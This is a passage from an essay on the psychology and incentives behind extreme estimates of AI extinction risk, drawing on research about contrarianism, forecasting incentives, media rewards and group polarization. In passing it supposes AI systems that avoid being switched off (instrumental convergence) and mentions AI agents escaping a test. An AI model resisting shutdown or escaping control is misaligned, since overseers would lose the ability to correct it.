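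*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024), the largest synthesis, makes even the correlation between need for uniqueness and conspiracy belief doubtful. It analysed 279 studies with 137,406 participants. The average correlation was .18, but it fell to .01 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17, so it is compatible with no link and with one almost as strong as the original. CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, from a British centre for research on security threats, likewise puts need for uniqueness among the factors with small effects.

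Biddlestone and colleagues found a stronger and steadier link with reactance, the only social motive for which they expected future studies to find a consistently positive correlation. The link with narcissism was also fairly strong, and need for uniqueness may explain part of it. *Narcissists' proneness to conspiracy belief is partly driven by a desire to be unique and heightened paranoia* (2021), a PsyPost news report on one study, says that need for uniqueness partly accounted for the link with grandiose narcissism, but no longer did once the analysis included other explanations such as paranoia.

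Almost all of this evidence is correlational. When Biddlestone and colleagues looked only at experiments, social motives as a group had no significant effect on conspiracy belief. They also had too few samples to analyse prestige, dominance or the overestimation of one's own knowledge. This literature therefore gives little support to the claim that people hold strange beliefs for status, because researchers have rarely measured the wish for status in a comparable way.

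### Does the taste for dissent carry over?

If some people are contrarian by temperament, they should dissent on unrelated subjects. Imhoff and Lamberty found that, across a list of 99 conspiracy theories, people who believed one tended to believe others. But the theories all accuse some group of plotting in secret, so distrust could explain the pattern without any wish to oppose the majority.

In *Conspiracy beliefs and majority influence*, Pummerer, Fock and colleagues (2025) tested the more general claim in five experiments with 1,669 participants. They told participants what a majority or a minority thought about an issue unrelated to conspiracies, such as building a tunnel, and then asked for their opinion. The majority influenced conspiracy believers no less than it influenced anyone else. This is good evidence against the view that conspiracy believers are contrarian in general. It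 is weaker evidence about people with a high need for uniqueness, because the experiments were not designed to compare their reactions.

Some people who hold a minority view may not know that it is one. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand reported in *Overconfidently conspiratorial* (2022) that conspiracy believers greatly overestimate how many people agree with them. Someone who thinks most people share his opinion can't hold it in order to differ from them, although he may still enjoy differing from officials or scientists. Similarly, a programmer who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 90% and believes that most of his colleagues privately agree is not behaving like a contrarian, even if he is wrong about them.

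### Why the findings transfer badly to AI risk

Estimates of AI risk differ from conspiracy theories in content. Reactance may correlate with conspiracy belief because conspiracy theories describe powerful people controlling everyone else, which reactant people resent. A forecast that a machine will escape its makers' control doesn't involve a plot, and neither does a forecast that engineers will control it. The claim that companies have secretly agreed to exaggerate the danger would be more like a conspiracy theory, but a person can hold either extreme view without believing that claim.

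Fear could also produce a correlation that looks like contrarianism. *The conspiratorial mind* (Bowes et al., 2023), a synthesis of 170 studies, found that seeing the world as dangerous was among the strongest correlates of conspiracy belief. People who see the world this way may well give high estimates of AI risk, and they would do so whether or not the people around them agreed.

*Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* raises another limitation of the usual questionnaires. Researchers tend to ask about claims with no good evidence behind them, so they can't easily tell whether a trait is associated with conspiracy theories in particular or with false beliefs in general. If it is associated with false beliefs in general, using it to explain the high-risk or low-risk view assumes that the view is false, which is what the two camps disagree about.

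Research on overconfidence depends even more on a known answer. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) examined issues on which scientists largely agree, including vaccination and genetically modified food. The people most opposed to the consensus scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. Critics of either extreme on AI risk might want to apply this finding to their opponents.

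To repeat the study for AI risk, a researcher would first need a consensus for people to oppose. The machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey were too divided to provide one. Even someone who answered 25%, well above the median, belonged to a large minority of the profession. The researcher would also need a test of relevant knowledge. Questions about how engineers train neural networks would identify people who know nothing about the technology, but Yampolskiy and LeCun could both pass and would still disagree about extinction.

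An estimate of 0% or 99% may still be overconfident, since it leaves little or no room for error on a question that specialists have not settled. This is a criticism of calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. It applies even to someone who has never wanted to differ from others, and it doesn't explain why a person is so confident.

Surveys of personality and attitudes to AI usually ask about something milder than extinction. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked each of 1,100 Germans to rate the risk of a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, ranging from creating jobs to perceiving humans as a threat. Personality traits influenced how risky and how beneficial the participants found AI. However, an average of such ratings measures general unease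 about the technology, and a person can be very uneasy about jobs or privacy while putting the chance of extinction near zero. Earlier studies that Brauner and colleagues review have the same limitation. In one, people who knew more about AI had more favourable attitudes towards it, but a favourable attitude does not show how likely someone thinks extinction is. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether contrarians are unusually common at either extreme.

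### From a correlation to a particular believer

Even a solid correlation between contrarianism and odd beliefs would not justify the usual accusation that a particular person holds an odd belief because he is a contrarian. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are strongly contrarian, and that 20% of them hold some odd belief, compared with 5% of the others. Then 20 strong contrarians and 45 other people would hold it, so most of those who held the belief would not be strongly contrarian.

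| | Hold the belief | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarians | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The correlation in this invented group is .18, the same as the uncorrected average that Biddlestone and colleagues report for need for uniqueness. But only 20 of the 65 believers, or 31%, are contrarians. Contrarians are a small part of the group, so most believers come from everyone else, even though everyone else is less likely to believe.

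Contrarianism accounts for the belief in at most 15 of the 20 contrarians who hold it, assuming that contrarians resemble everyone else in other respects. At the ordinary rate of 5%, 5 of them would have believed anyway. The 15 make up 23% of all believers, so a critic who picked a believer at random and blamed contrarianism would be wrong more than three times in four.

The accusation is stronger when few people without the trait hold the belief. If 5 of the 100 contrarians held it and only 1 of the 900 others did, five in six believers would be contrarian, and the trait would probably explain why most of them believe it. To show that high-risk estimates of 99% or low-risk estimates of exactly zero fit this example, critics would need to know how often people without the trait arrive at those figures. They can't infer this from the fact that few specialists give them. The first example is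 a better guide to estimates of 25% or more, which are common among researchers.

The base rates of these traits also vary between groups. If half the members of a forum had a strong need for uniqueness, we should expect about half of those with a high p(doom) to have it too, even if the trait had no effect on anyone's estimate. So a survey showing that worried forum members are more contrarian than the general public would be little evidence that contrarianism made them worried. It would be more useful to compare them with members of the same forum who are not worried.

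### Judging dissenters by their record

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests assessing dissenters by their answers to other disputed questions on which the right answer is now clear, which avoids guessing at their motives. Under this test, people who got those questions right deserve more attention when they dissent on an open question. Neither a strong need for uniqueness nor modesty determines whether a person passes.

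Who passes depends largely on which questions are chosen. Suppose the majority was right on seven of ten settled questions. One person always opposes the majority, another always follows it, and a third judges independently and is right 80% of the time.

| | Score on all ten | Score on the three the majority got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposes the majority | 3 | 3 |
| Always follows the majority | 7 | 0 |
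| Judges independently | 8 on average | 2.4 on average |

The independent judge does best on the full list, and the habitual contrarian does worst. But the habitual contrarian gets a perfect score if the examiner uses only questions on which the crowd was wrong. The list therefore has to include many questions on which the crowd was right, and the examiner has to choose them before seeing anyone's answers.

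People also disagree about which questions are settled. Yudkowsky considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics clearly settled, but Aaronson, who is well informed, doubts it. If the answer key includes the examiner's own disputed opinions, high scores will mostly go to people who think like the examiner.

Good judgement on one subject may not carry over to another. A person who was right about quantum mechanics or religion has shown some ability to reason against social pressure, but predicting whether engineers can control a new technology may require different skills. Predictions about what AI systems would be able to do by a given date would be more relevant, but even a good record on those may not show which extreme view is right. A person could correctly foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about whether capable systems will turn on people, or correctly foresee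 that today's systems would be manageable and be wrong about their successors.

A record of predictions is also hard to interpret if the forecaster stood to gain from making them sound dramatic. People who don't enjoy disagreeing with others may still make extreme predictions when an audience rewards them for it.

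## Rewards for extreme predictions

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, thinks incentives help explain why some people who know AI well warn of human extinction. He argues this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the weekly newsletter The Batch. The letter is undated but probably appeared at Halloween 2024, since the same issue discusses the September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

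Most of the incentives on Ng's list are commercial. Companies that train large models have pressed governments to regulate their competitors, including those that release models openly. Some entrepreneurs have used the danger to attract investors, reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also cheap publicity, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one. People who hope to sell compliance services gain from any law that AI companies have to follow.

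A law can cost a large company money and still help it. Suppose every developer has to spend $10 million a year on compliance. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company may gain more from the start-up's difficulties than it spends on compliance.

These motives explain moderate alarm better than near-certainty of doom. A company looking for investors wants them to believe that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its engineers can control it. If its executives put the chance that the technology will kill everyone at 99%, investors would have little reason to fund the company, and legislators could justify closing it. Compliance consultants also depend on AI companies staying in business.

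Ng's remarks about attention fit the extremes better. He says he has seen people start with mild statements, get some attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. That bias alone might keep people at their first estimate. But if praise leads them to raise it, consistency makes it embarrassing to lower it again, so they are more likely to move up than down.

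Ng gives no names, dates or figures for this process, and AI systems improved quickly while he was watching it. Someone who was mildly worried in 2020 and very frightened in 2024 may have been reacting to the technology. Ng concedes that the motivations behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess", and says he usually argues about a policy's effects instead of its supporters' motives. He thinks arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

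His more recent criticism focuses on organised groups. According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), he published a thread in March 2026 on how to distinguish genuine concern about AI from messages that opponents have engineered. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview, filed that August, in which he argued that a few large AI companies exaggerate the risks to obtain regulation that protects their position. Both are second-hand accounts. What a company stands to gain from a claim is easier to establish than what a person thinks, but it does not show whether the company's staff believe the claim.

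### A prize for being right

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economic forecasters who compete for publicity. It assumes that all forecasters know the true odds of each outcome, and that those who predict the actual outcome share the publicity equally.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this year. Each has to predict either safety or disaster, and those who are right share a prize worth 1.

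| Number predicting safety | Number predicting disaster | Expected prize for predicting safety | Expected prize for predicting disaster | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.09 | – | anyone, who would expect 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1 | nobody |
| 8 | 2 | 0.9 ÷ 8 = 0.1125 | 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 | either disaster forecaster, who would expect 0.1 |

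The stable arrangement is nine predictions of safety and one of disaster. If one of the nine switched, he would have to share the prize for predicting disaster and would expect 0.05. If the lone dissenter switched, she would share the prize for predicting safety with nine others and would expect 0.09. Her motive makes her sound like an extremist, even though she believes exactly what the others believe.

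Laster and colleagues show that this holds generally when publicity is all that matters. If *N* forecasters agree that an outcome *x* has probability *f*(*x*), the number who predict it will be

*n*(*x*) = *N* × *f*(*x*).

The predictions therefore split in proportion to the true odds. If an outsider knew that everyone was competing for the prize and saw that one in ten predicted disaster, they could infer that the chance of disaster was 10%.

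Forecasters bunch together when their employers also care about accuracy. In the example, suppose anyone whose prediction fails pays a fine. The dissenter has a 90% chance of paying it, compared with 10% if she joins the majority. A fine of just over 0.0125, an eighth of what each forecaster expects to win, is enough to make her switch, and all ten then predict safety.

To test the theory, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 129 firms, published between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters to value publicity most, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, to value it least. The independents' forecasts differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, and the corporations' by 0.37. Departing from the average usually made forecasts less accurate, and only one of 38 firms with long records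 beat the average forecast over the whole period. However, the type of firm explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the average, and independent forecasters may have used different methods or been overconfident.

Real forecasters also know different things. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who each combine public information with private information. Suppose everyone knows that growth averages 2%, one forecaster's own research points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%. In a contest that only the closest of very many forecasts can win, she does best to say about 3.24%, because fewer rivals will share the prize if growth turns out to be far from the average.

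She has a reason to move towards the average instead if she wants clients to think she is well informed and they take forecasts at face value. Clients will judge her research by how close it came to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 3%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that finding would say 2.5%, so she says 2.5% too. Clients who understand this stop taking forecasts at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise but don't lean towards the average. A forecaster who knows she is unusually able is tempted to move away from the average, because well-informed people's forecasts stray further from it.

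A concern for reputation can therefore produce either caution or exaggeration. Recent studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts, reviewed by Ottaviani and Sørensen, point to exaggeration, though some economists question whether such biases are statistically significant. A researcher unsure of her own ability has a reason to stay close to what her colleagues expect. She would then give a lower p(doom) in public if her department finds the subject of extinction silly, and a higher one if she works in an organisation full of worried people.

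### When being right never pays

The prize model does not work for extinction because nobody would survive to award or enjoy the prize. In the ten-person example, a forecaster who predicts extinction expects a payoff of zero, while one who joins the other nine in predicting safety expects 0.09. All ten therefore predict safety, even though each thinks extinction has a 10% chance. The hope of being proved right cannot explain why anyone predicts human extinction.

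The hope of being proved right gives people a better reason to predict survival than catastrophe. Someone who says the risk is zero can say so for years if he is right, and nobody will be left to blame him if he is wrong. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology panics, ends her Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* by asking whether "AI doomers" will admit they were wrong if no catastrophe comes. She believes they will not. When a reader asked in the comments whether she would admit she was wrong if one did come, another reader answered no, "because we'll be dead by then".

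People who expect extinction can still win credit for predicting smaller events that come first. Someone who had said that AI agents would escape from a test could point to the Hugging Face attack. People who give a date can lose credit if it passes without the predicted event. Someone who wants attention without that risk can avoid dates, so that an uneventful year doesn't prove them wrong.

Forecasters who predict human extinction can be rewarded for it only before it happens, with attention, praise or money. Laster and colleagues consider this kind of reward in their Rolodex hypothesis, named after the rotating card files in which journalists used to keep telephone numbers. Under this hypothesis, decision-makers want to hear the best and worst cases as well as the most likely one, so a journalist keeps the numbers of a reliable pessimist and a reliable optimist. These forecasters get publicity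 whether or not they are right, and the hypothesis predicts that they will lean the same way every year.

Suppose a news programme runs ten interviews a month and gives three to people who predict extinction, three to people who call the danger imaginary and four to people in between. Ten experts all privately put the risk at 10%, but each chooses which opinion to express, and those who express the same opinion split its interviews equally. If three predict extinction, three dismiss the danger and four take the middle position, each expert gets one interview. An expert who switched from the middle to either extreme would get three-quarters of an interview on average, and one who switched from an extreme to the middle would get four-fifths. Nobody would gain by switching, so six of the ten keep expressing extreme views that none of them holds.

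In the prize model, we could infer the true odds from the number of people predicting disaster, but here we can infer only what kind of guests the producer likes. The same number would predict disaster whether all ten experts believed the risk was 1% or 60%. Crowding also reduces the reward for predicting extinction. If two more people begin to predict it, five people share three interviews and get 0.6 each, so a newcomer who wants attention does better by dismissing the danger.

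The example leaves out that most experts would rather not say things they don't believe. It is more realistic as a selection effect, where the producer picks guests who sincerely hold extreme views.

### Famous forecasters and accurate ones

People would gain little by exaggerating if audiences rewarded accuracy, but *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) gives reasons to doubt that audiences do. The study used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. In a 2013 interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell says that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for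 the others.

Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data. Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited his prediction to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for a $250 pair. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell and Fang argue that because extreme events are rare, people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who rely on intuition often do. Suppose that 90 careful forecasters each have a 2% chance of predicting a particular crash, and ten excitable ones each have a 50% chance. When the crash comes, about seven people will have predicted it, five of them excitable. Their laboratory studies found that people who make wild but successful bets are remembered for them, although they are the worst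 predictors on average. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that we may end up giving forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks".

Three years is a short period, and a bad record does not show why a forecaster was bold. Denrell says he chose these forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic. But Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the newspaper ran a contest and usually wrote an article about the winner, so some of the bold forecasts may have been deliberate gambles that the forecasters themselves thought unlikely to come true.

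Psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts for much longer. He collected predictions from 284 of them over 20 years, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, and Journal of Accountancy puts the total at 82,361 predictions. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts whom the media sought out were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Producers may be drawn to overconfident experts, or fame may make experts overconfident. Either way, frequent television appearances are no reason to give someone's p(doom) extra weight.

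Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years but were less accurate on average. A confident expert with a single theory of how AI must turn out could therefore be the one who is right, but a listener who has to choose an expert in advance would do better with a fox.

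In this research, a bold forecast can still agree with the majority. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, while the most overconfident, who also expected her to win, gave her 95% or 98%. He also advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident. A producer who likes certainty can be as pleased with a guest who says 99% as with one who says zero, but a researcher who says "somewhere between 2% and 30%" is a poor guest.

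None of these studies covered AI risk. Economists and political experts make many forecasts that events soon confirm or refute, so a researcher can calculate their average error, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction. The studies do show that audiences can go on rewarding bold forecasts even when they have the means to check them.

### Rewards for dismissing the danger

The reasoning behind Ng's list also applies to those who dismiss the danger. A company that releases its models openly gains if legislators think the danger is imaginary, just as a rival with closed models may gain if legislators are afraid. The Batch calls the veto of SB 1047 a "narrow escape" for companies and laboratories in California, which implies they had something to lose from the bill. Ng says openly that he supports open-source AI, which helps readers allow for his preferences, and he encourages others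 to state their own motives.

In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, a blog post he wrote between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how business interests influence views about AI. He places people who want to "accelerate AI at all cost" at one end of a spectrum and those who expect doom at the other. He writes that the first position is common among people in industry who build AI models, and especially among the venture capitalists who fund them. These developers and investors have an obvious financial reason to believe that faster development is safe. But a venture capitalist who expected AI to kill everyone would probably invest in something else, so the pattern could arise even if financial incentives never changed anyone's mind.

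Past statements can commit people to low estimates as firmly as to high ones. Suppose a professor told a newspaper in 2015 that only people who had seen too many films worried about AI. She repeated the remark in lectures and students laughed. By 2026 she has private doubts, but raising her estimate to 10% would mean admitting that she had mocked people for a reasonable concern, so she says "practically zero" again. This is the process that Ng describes, and the reward in this case is the students' laughter.

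People who express the high-risk view have long risked ridicule. Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?*, which is itself critical of that view, acknowledges that many people laughed at the idea of extinction by AI and cited it as proof that its supporters were silly. Weiss-Blatt's article, for example, accuses Yudkowsky and others of running "Panic-as-a-Business" and quotes LeCun as saying that "AI doomism" is becoming hard to distinguish from an apocalyptic religion. A young researcher who reads this learns that some senior people may think less of her if she agrees with Yudkowsky. Mockery would do less harm to an eminent researcher, as the countersignalling model would suggest.

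People also have professional reasons to protect the reputation of their field. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, an earlier Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng worries that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from AI. If such talk does deter them, departments and companies that need recruits have an interest in reassuring them. The concern may still be sincere, and it would be justified if the danger were negligible.

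Marketing is a weaker explanation of the high-risk view than it seems, because most companies try to hide the dangers of their products. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport wants to show how absurd such statements by AI companies are, but the comparison also suggests that they are bad advertising. However, a fire risk has no appeal to truck buyers, while a warning about AI may suggest to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

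In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport instead attributes the companies' conduct to an ideological commitment to superintelligence. If he is right, their executives mostly mean what they say, and the question is why they believe it.

### Which audience pays whom

Around 2010, people who predicted extinction by AI could win respect on LessWrong, but they had little hope of a large audience elsewhere, and most machine-learning researchers had no reason to admire them for it. Those who adopted the high-risk view then were not seeking the publicity that came later, though they may well have wanted the approval of a few hundred people on a forum. Researchers who dismissed the danger shared the prevailing view in their profession and gained little attention by saying so.

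Donors became an important audience during the following decade. Weiss-Blatt reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in funding in 2021. According to Fast Company, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became the largest funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and promoted AI safety within it. People could now earn a living by working on AI risk. Donors who fear extinction are unlikely to fund someone who thinks it impossible, so these salaries reward the high-risk view even if no donor asks anyone to exaggerate.

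Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in late 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Fast Company article argues that effective altruists then had a motive to persuade the world that AI threatened its existence, because this would win back respect and let them say "I told you so". Its author also has "no doubt" that most of them are sincerely alarmed. The claim is therefore that the motive made them louder about a danger they may have believed in for years.

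In 2023 the mass media also took up extreme predictions about AI. *Time* published Yudkowsky's call to stop AI development, by airstrikes on data centres if necessary, and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. An opinion that had mostly brought ridicule outside a small circle could now bring invitations to speak. The ridicule continued and reached a larger audience too. Journalists needed sceptics to disagree with the new guests, so both extremes gained attention that neither could have had in 2010.

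By 2026, investors and legislators were listening as well, and they may want to hear different things. In a May podcast episode, *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, Newport (2026) argued that apocalyptic talk had hurt the AI companies' business and that their chief executives were backing away from it. According to a published summary of the episode, he attributed the change to planned share listings, worsening public opinion and more sceptical journalism. Three months later, Ng was still accusing large companies of spreading fear to shape regulation. Both could be partly right, since an executive might stress the danger to a legislator drafting a law but assure a fund manager considering buying shares that the technology is under control.

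People seldom answer to all these audiences at once. A researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction and an engineer who holds shares in an AI company can have financial reasons to interpret the same news in opposite ways. Each one's colleagues are likely to share those reasons, and many people care more from day to day about their colleagues' approval than about the opinion of a journalist or an investor.

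## How groups can make shared beliefs more extreme

Some people adopt their colleagues' opinions to win approval, but a group can also become more extreme when all its members reason honestly, or even when nobody changes their mind. Social scientists have described several ways this happens, and each can push a group's estimates of AI risk up or down, depending on who joins and what they already believe.

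### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose 1,000 people have read about AI risk, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 10.5%. A forum for people worried about AI attracts all the most worried readers and a quarter of those in the middle. A laboratory where people think the worry is silly attracts all the least worried readers and another quarter of those in the middle.

| Estimate | All readers | Join the forum | Join the laboratory |
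|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean estimate | 10.5% | 35% | 2.5% |

The forum's mean is fourteen times the laboratory's, even though nobody has changed their mind, exaggerated or sought status. Measured in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), the forum's mean is about 4.6 times higher than that of the readers as a whole, and the laboratory's is about 4.6 times lower. In percentage points, the forum's mean is much further from the readers' than the laboratory's is, so an observer who thinks in percentages will notice the forum and may overlook the laboratory.

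The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations acquire a character because they attract, hire and keep similar people. Schneider and colleagues (1998) later tested this with about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. The study did not measure beliefs, and some of the managers may have become more alike after they were hired.

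Recruitment in AI safety probably works in a similar way. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes a common argument that a newcomer can double his impact by bringing in "two other people like me". The post objects that nobody would do research if everyone followed this reasoning. A recruiter who looks for people like himself will tend to find people who already share his worries.

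LessWrong's members come from a narrow part of society. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a post on the forum, 56.5% of them work in computing and 67.1% are atheists. But a background in computing can't explain their high estimates of AI risk, because machine-learning researchers have the same background and typically give lower estimates. A critic who attributes the high estimates to the kind of people who join the forum needs to know what members thought about AI before they joined.

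A group can also become more extreme when members leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that dissatisfied members can complain or leave, and that when they leave, the group loses its most useful critics. If half of the forum members who said 10% get tired of the gloom and quit, the group's mean estimate rises from 35% to 43%. The remaining members also hear fewer objections, so some of them may raise their estimates.

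Yudkowsky described this process in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), comparing it to the way a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. He drew on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study by Leon Festinger and two colleagues of a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world. They reported that committed members became more eager to spread their beliefs after the flood failed to arrive. Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). Using Festinger's own papers, he argues that members soon abandoned the belief and that the researchers had interfered with the group. Regardless of this case, a group's average view becomes more extreme when its moderate members leave, but the case is much weaker evidence than psychologists long supposed.

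Old posts and e-mails could show which process has affected a real group. If selection explains the group's high average estimate, most members already had high estimates when they joined. If departures explain it, the people who left had lower estimates shortly before leaving than those who stayed.

### Which arguments members hear

Groups tend to discuss what all their members already know. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but few did when each member had only part of the case for him, because they spent their time on the facts they had in common. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer.

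The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied a similar idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He argued that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. People who fear AI have reason to spend years looking for ways it could go wrong, and donors will pay them to look. People who find the danger implausible usually work on something else and don't write down why.

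Suppose there are ten good arguments for expecting a catastrophe, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten good arguments against, each of which divides them by 1.5. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all twenty should stay at 10%. If she instead hears eight of the arguments for and two of the arguments against, her odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power six, or about 11, and her estimate reaches 56%. She weighed each argument correctly but wrongly assumed that she had heard a fair sample.

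A defender of the high-risk view can reply that their side may have more good arguments. Volcanologists also produce more reasons to expect eruptions than the general public does, and nobody treats this as a bias. Selection also doesn't make a particular argument unsound. A critic who suspects that the worried side has had more researchers can give less weight to the number of its arguments, but still has to answer the strongest ones.

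Another reply is that AI companies and investors have the money and the motive to publish arguments that AI is safe. This is only partly convincing, because ignoring a warning is often easier for a company than refuting it. The best evidence would come from paying capable sceptics to spend as long on the question as worried researchers have, and seeing whether they find new arguments or repeat familiar ones.

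LessWrong's design also affects what its members read. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and users' votes count for more as other people upvote their posts. Suppose 60 new users each give a sceptical post one point, while 20 long-standing members each take away five. The post scores minus 40, although three-quarters of the voters liked it. Long-standing members may know which objections earlier posts have answered, so giving their votes more weight could improve the forum. But it would also bury a good objection that most of them found annoying.

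People who dismiss the danger may also have heard only some of the arguments. Field found that only 21% of the AI experts in his survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who were least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may have made the other experts worried, or being worried may have led them to read more. Either way, some experts estimated the risk as low without having encountered one of the central arguments for concern.

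### Discussion among people who already agree

Discussion can make a group's opinions more extreme even when its members stay the same, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969), in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, had small groups of French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle and Americans. The students began with a mildly favourable opinion of de Gaulle and a mildly unfavourable one of Americans, and discussion strengthened both.

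Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) repeated the test with adults in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* Groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Most groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and their members agreed with each other more afterwards. The shifts also appeared in the opinions people gave anonymously, so participants were not merely going along with the group in public.

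Status could explain part of the effect. Under normative influence, people agree with others to be accepted by them, and someone who wants admiration may go slightly further than the rest in the direction the group approves. Under informational influence, people change their minds because others give them evidence or reasons they hadn't considered. Five friends who each know a different reason to worry about AI could all become more worried after sharing those reasons over dinner, even if none of them cared what the others thought of them. *Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis* (Isenberg, 1986) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both processes occur, but that the exchange of arguments has the larger effect.

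We can sometimes tell whether arguments or a desire for approval made the friends' estimates more extreme. If arguments did, the estimates should stop changing once the friends have heard each other's reasons, and a recording of the conversation should persuade a stranger. If the friends want approval, learning each other's numbers should be enough to shift their own, and their anonymous estimates may be less extreme than the ones they give at dinner.

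Group polarization is hard to apply to p(doom) because the theory predicts movement away from a neutral midpoint, and a probability of extinction has no obvious midpoint, unlike a questionnaire that runs from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". Forum members who start at 20% lean towards safety if the midpoint is 50%, but towards worry if it is the 10% that machine-learning researchers typically give. We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether their estimates should rise or fall until we know which midpoint they have in mind.

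### Counting one opinion many times

Trusting well-informed people is often reasonable, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same source. Suppose a programmer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She then hears a respected researcher explain why he is worried, and she decides that his testimony should triple her odds, which raises her estimate to 25%. Over the next month, two colleagues tell her that they are worried too, and she triples her odds each time, reaching 75%. If both colleagues were only repeating what the researcher had told them, she should have stayed at 25%.

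The same error can make an estimate too low just as easily as too high. If the researcher and the two colleagues had each dismissed the danger, and she had divided her odds by three each time, she would have ended at 0.4%. She would have been justified in dividing only once, which would have given 3.6%.

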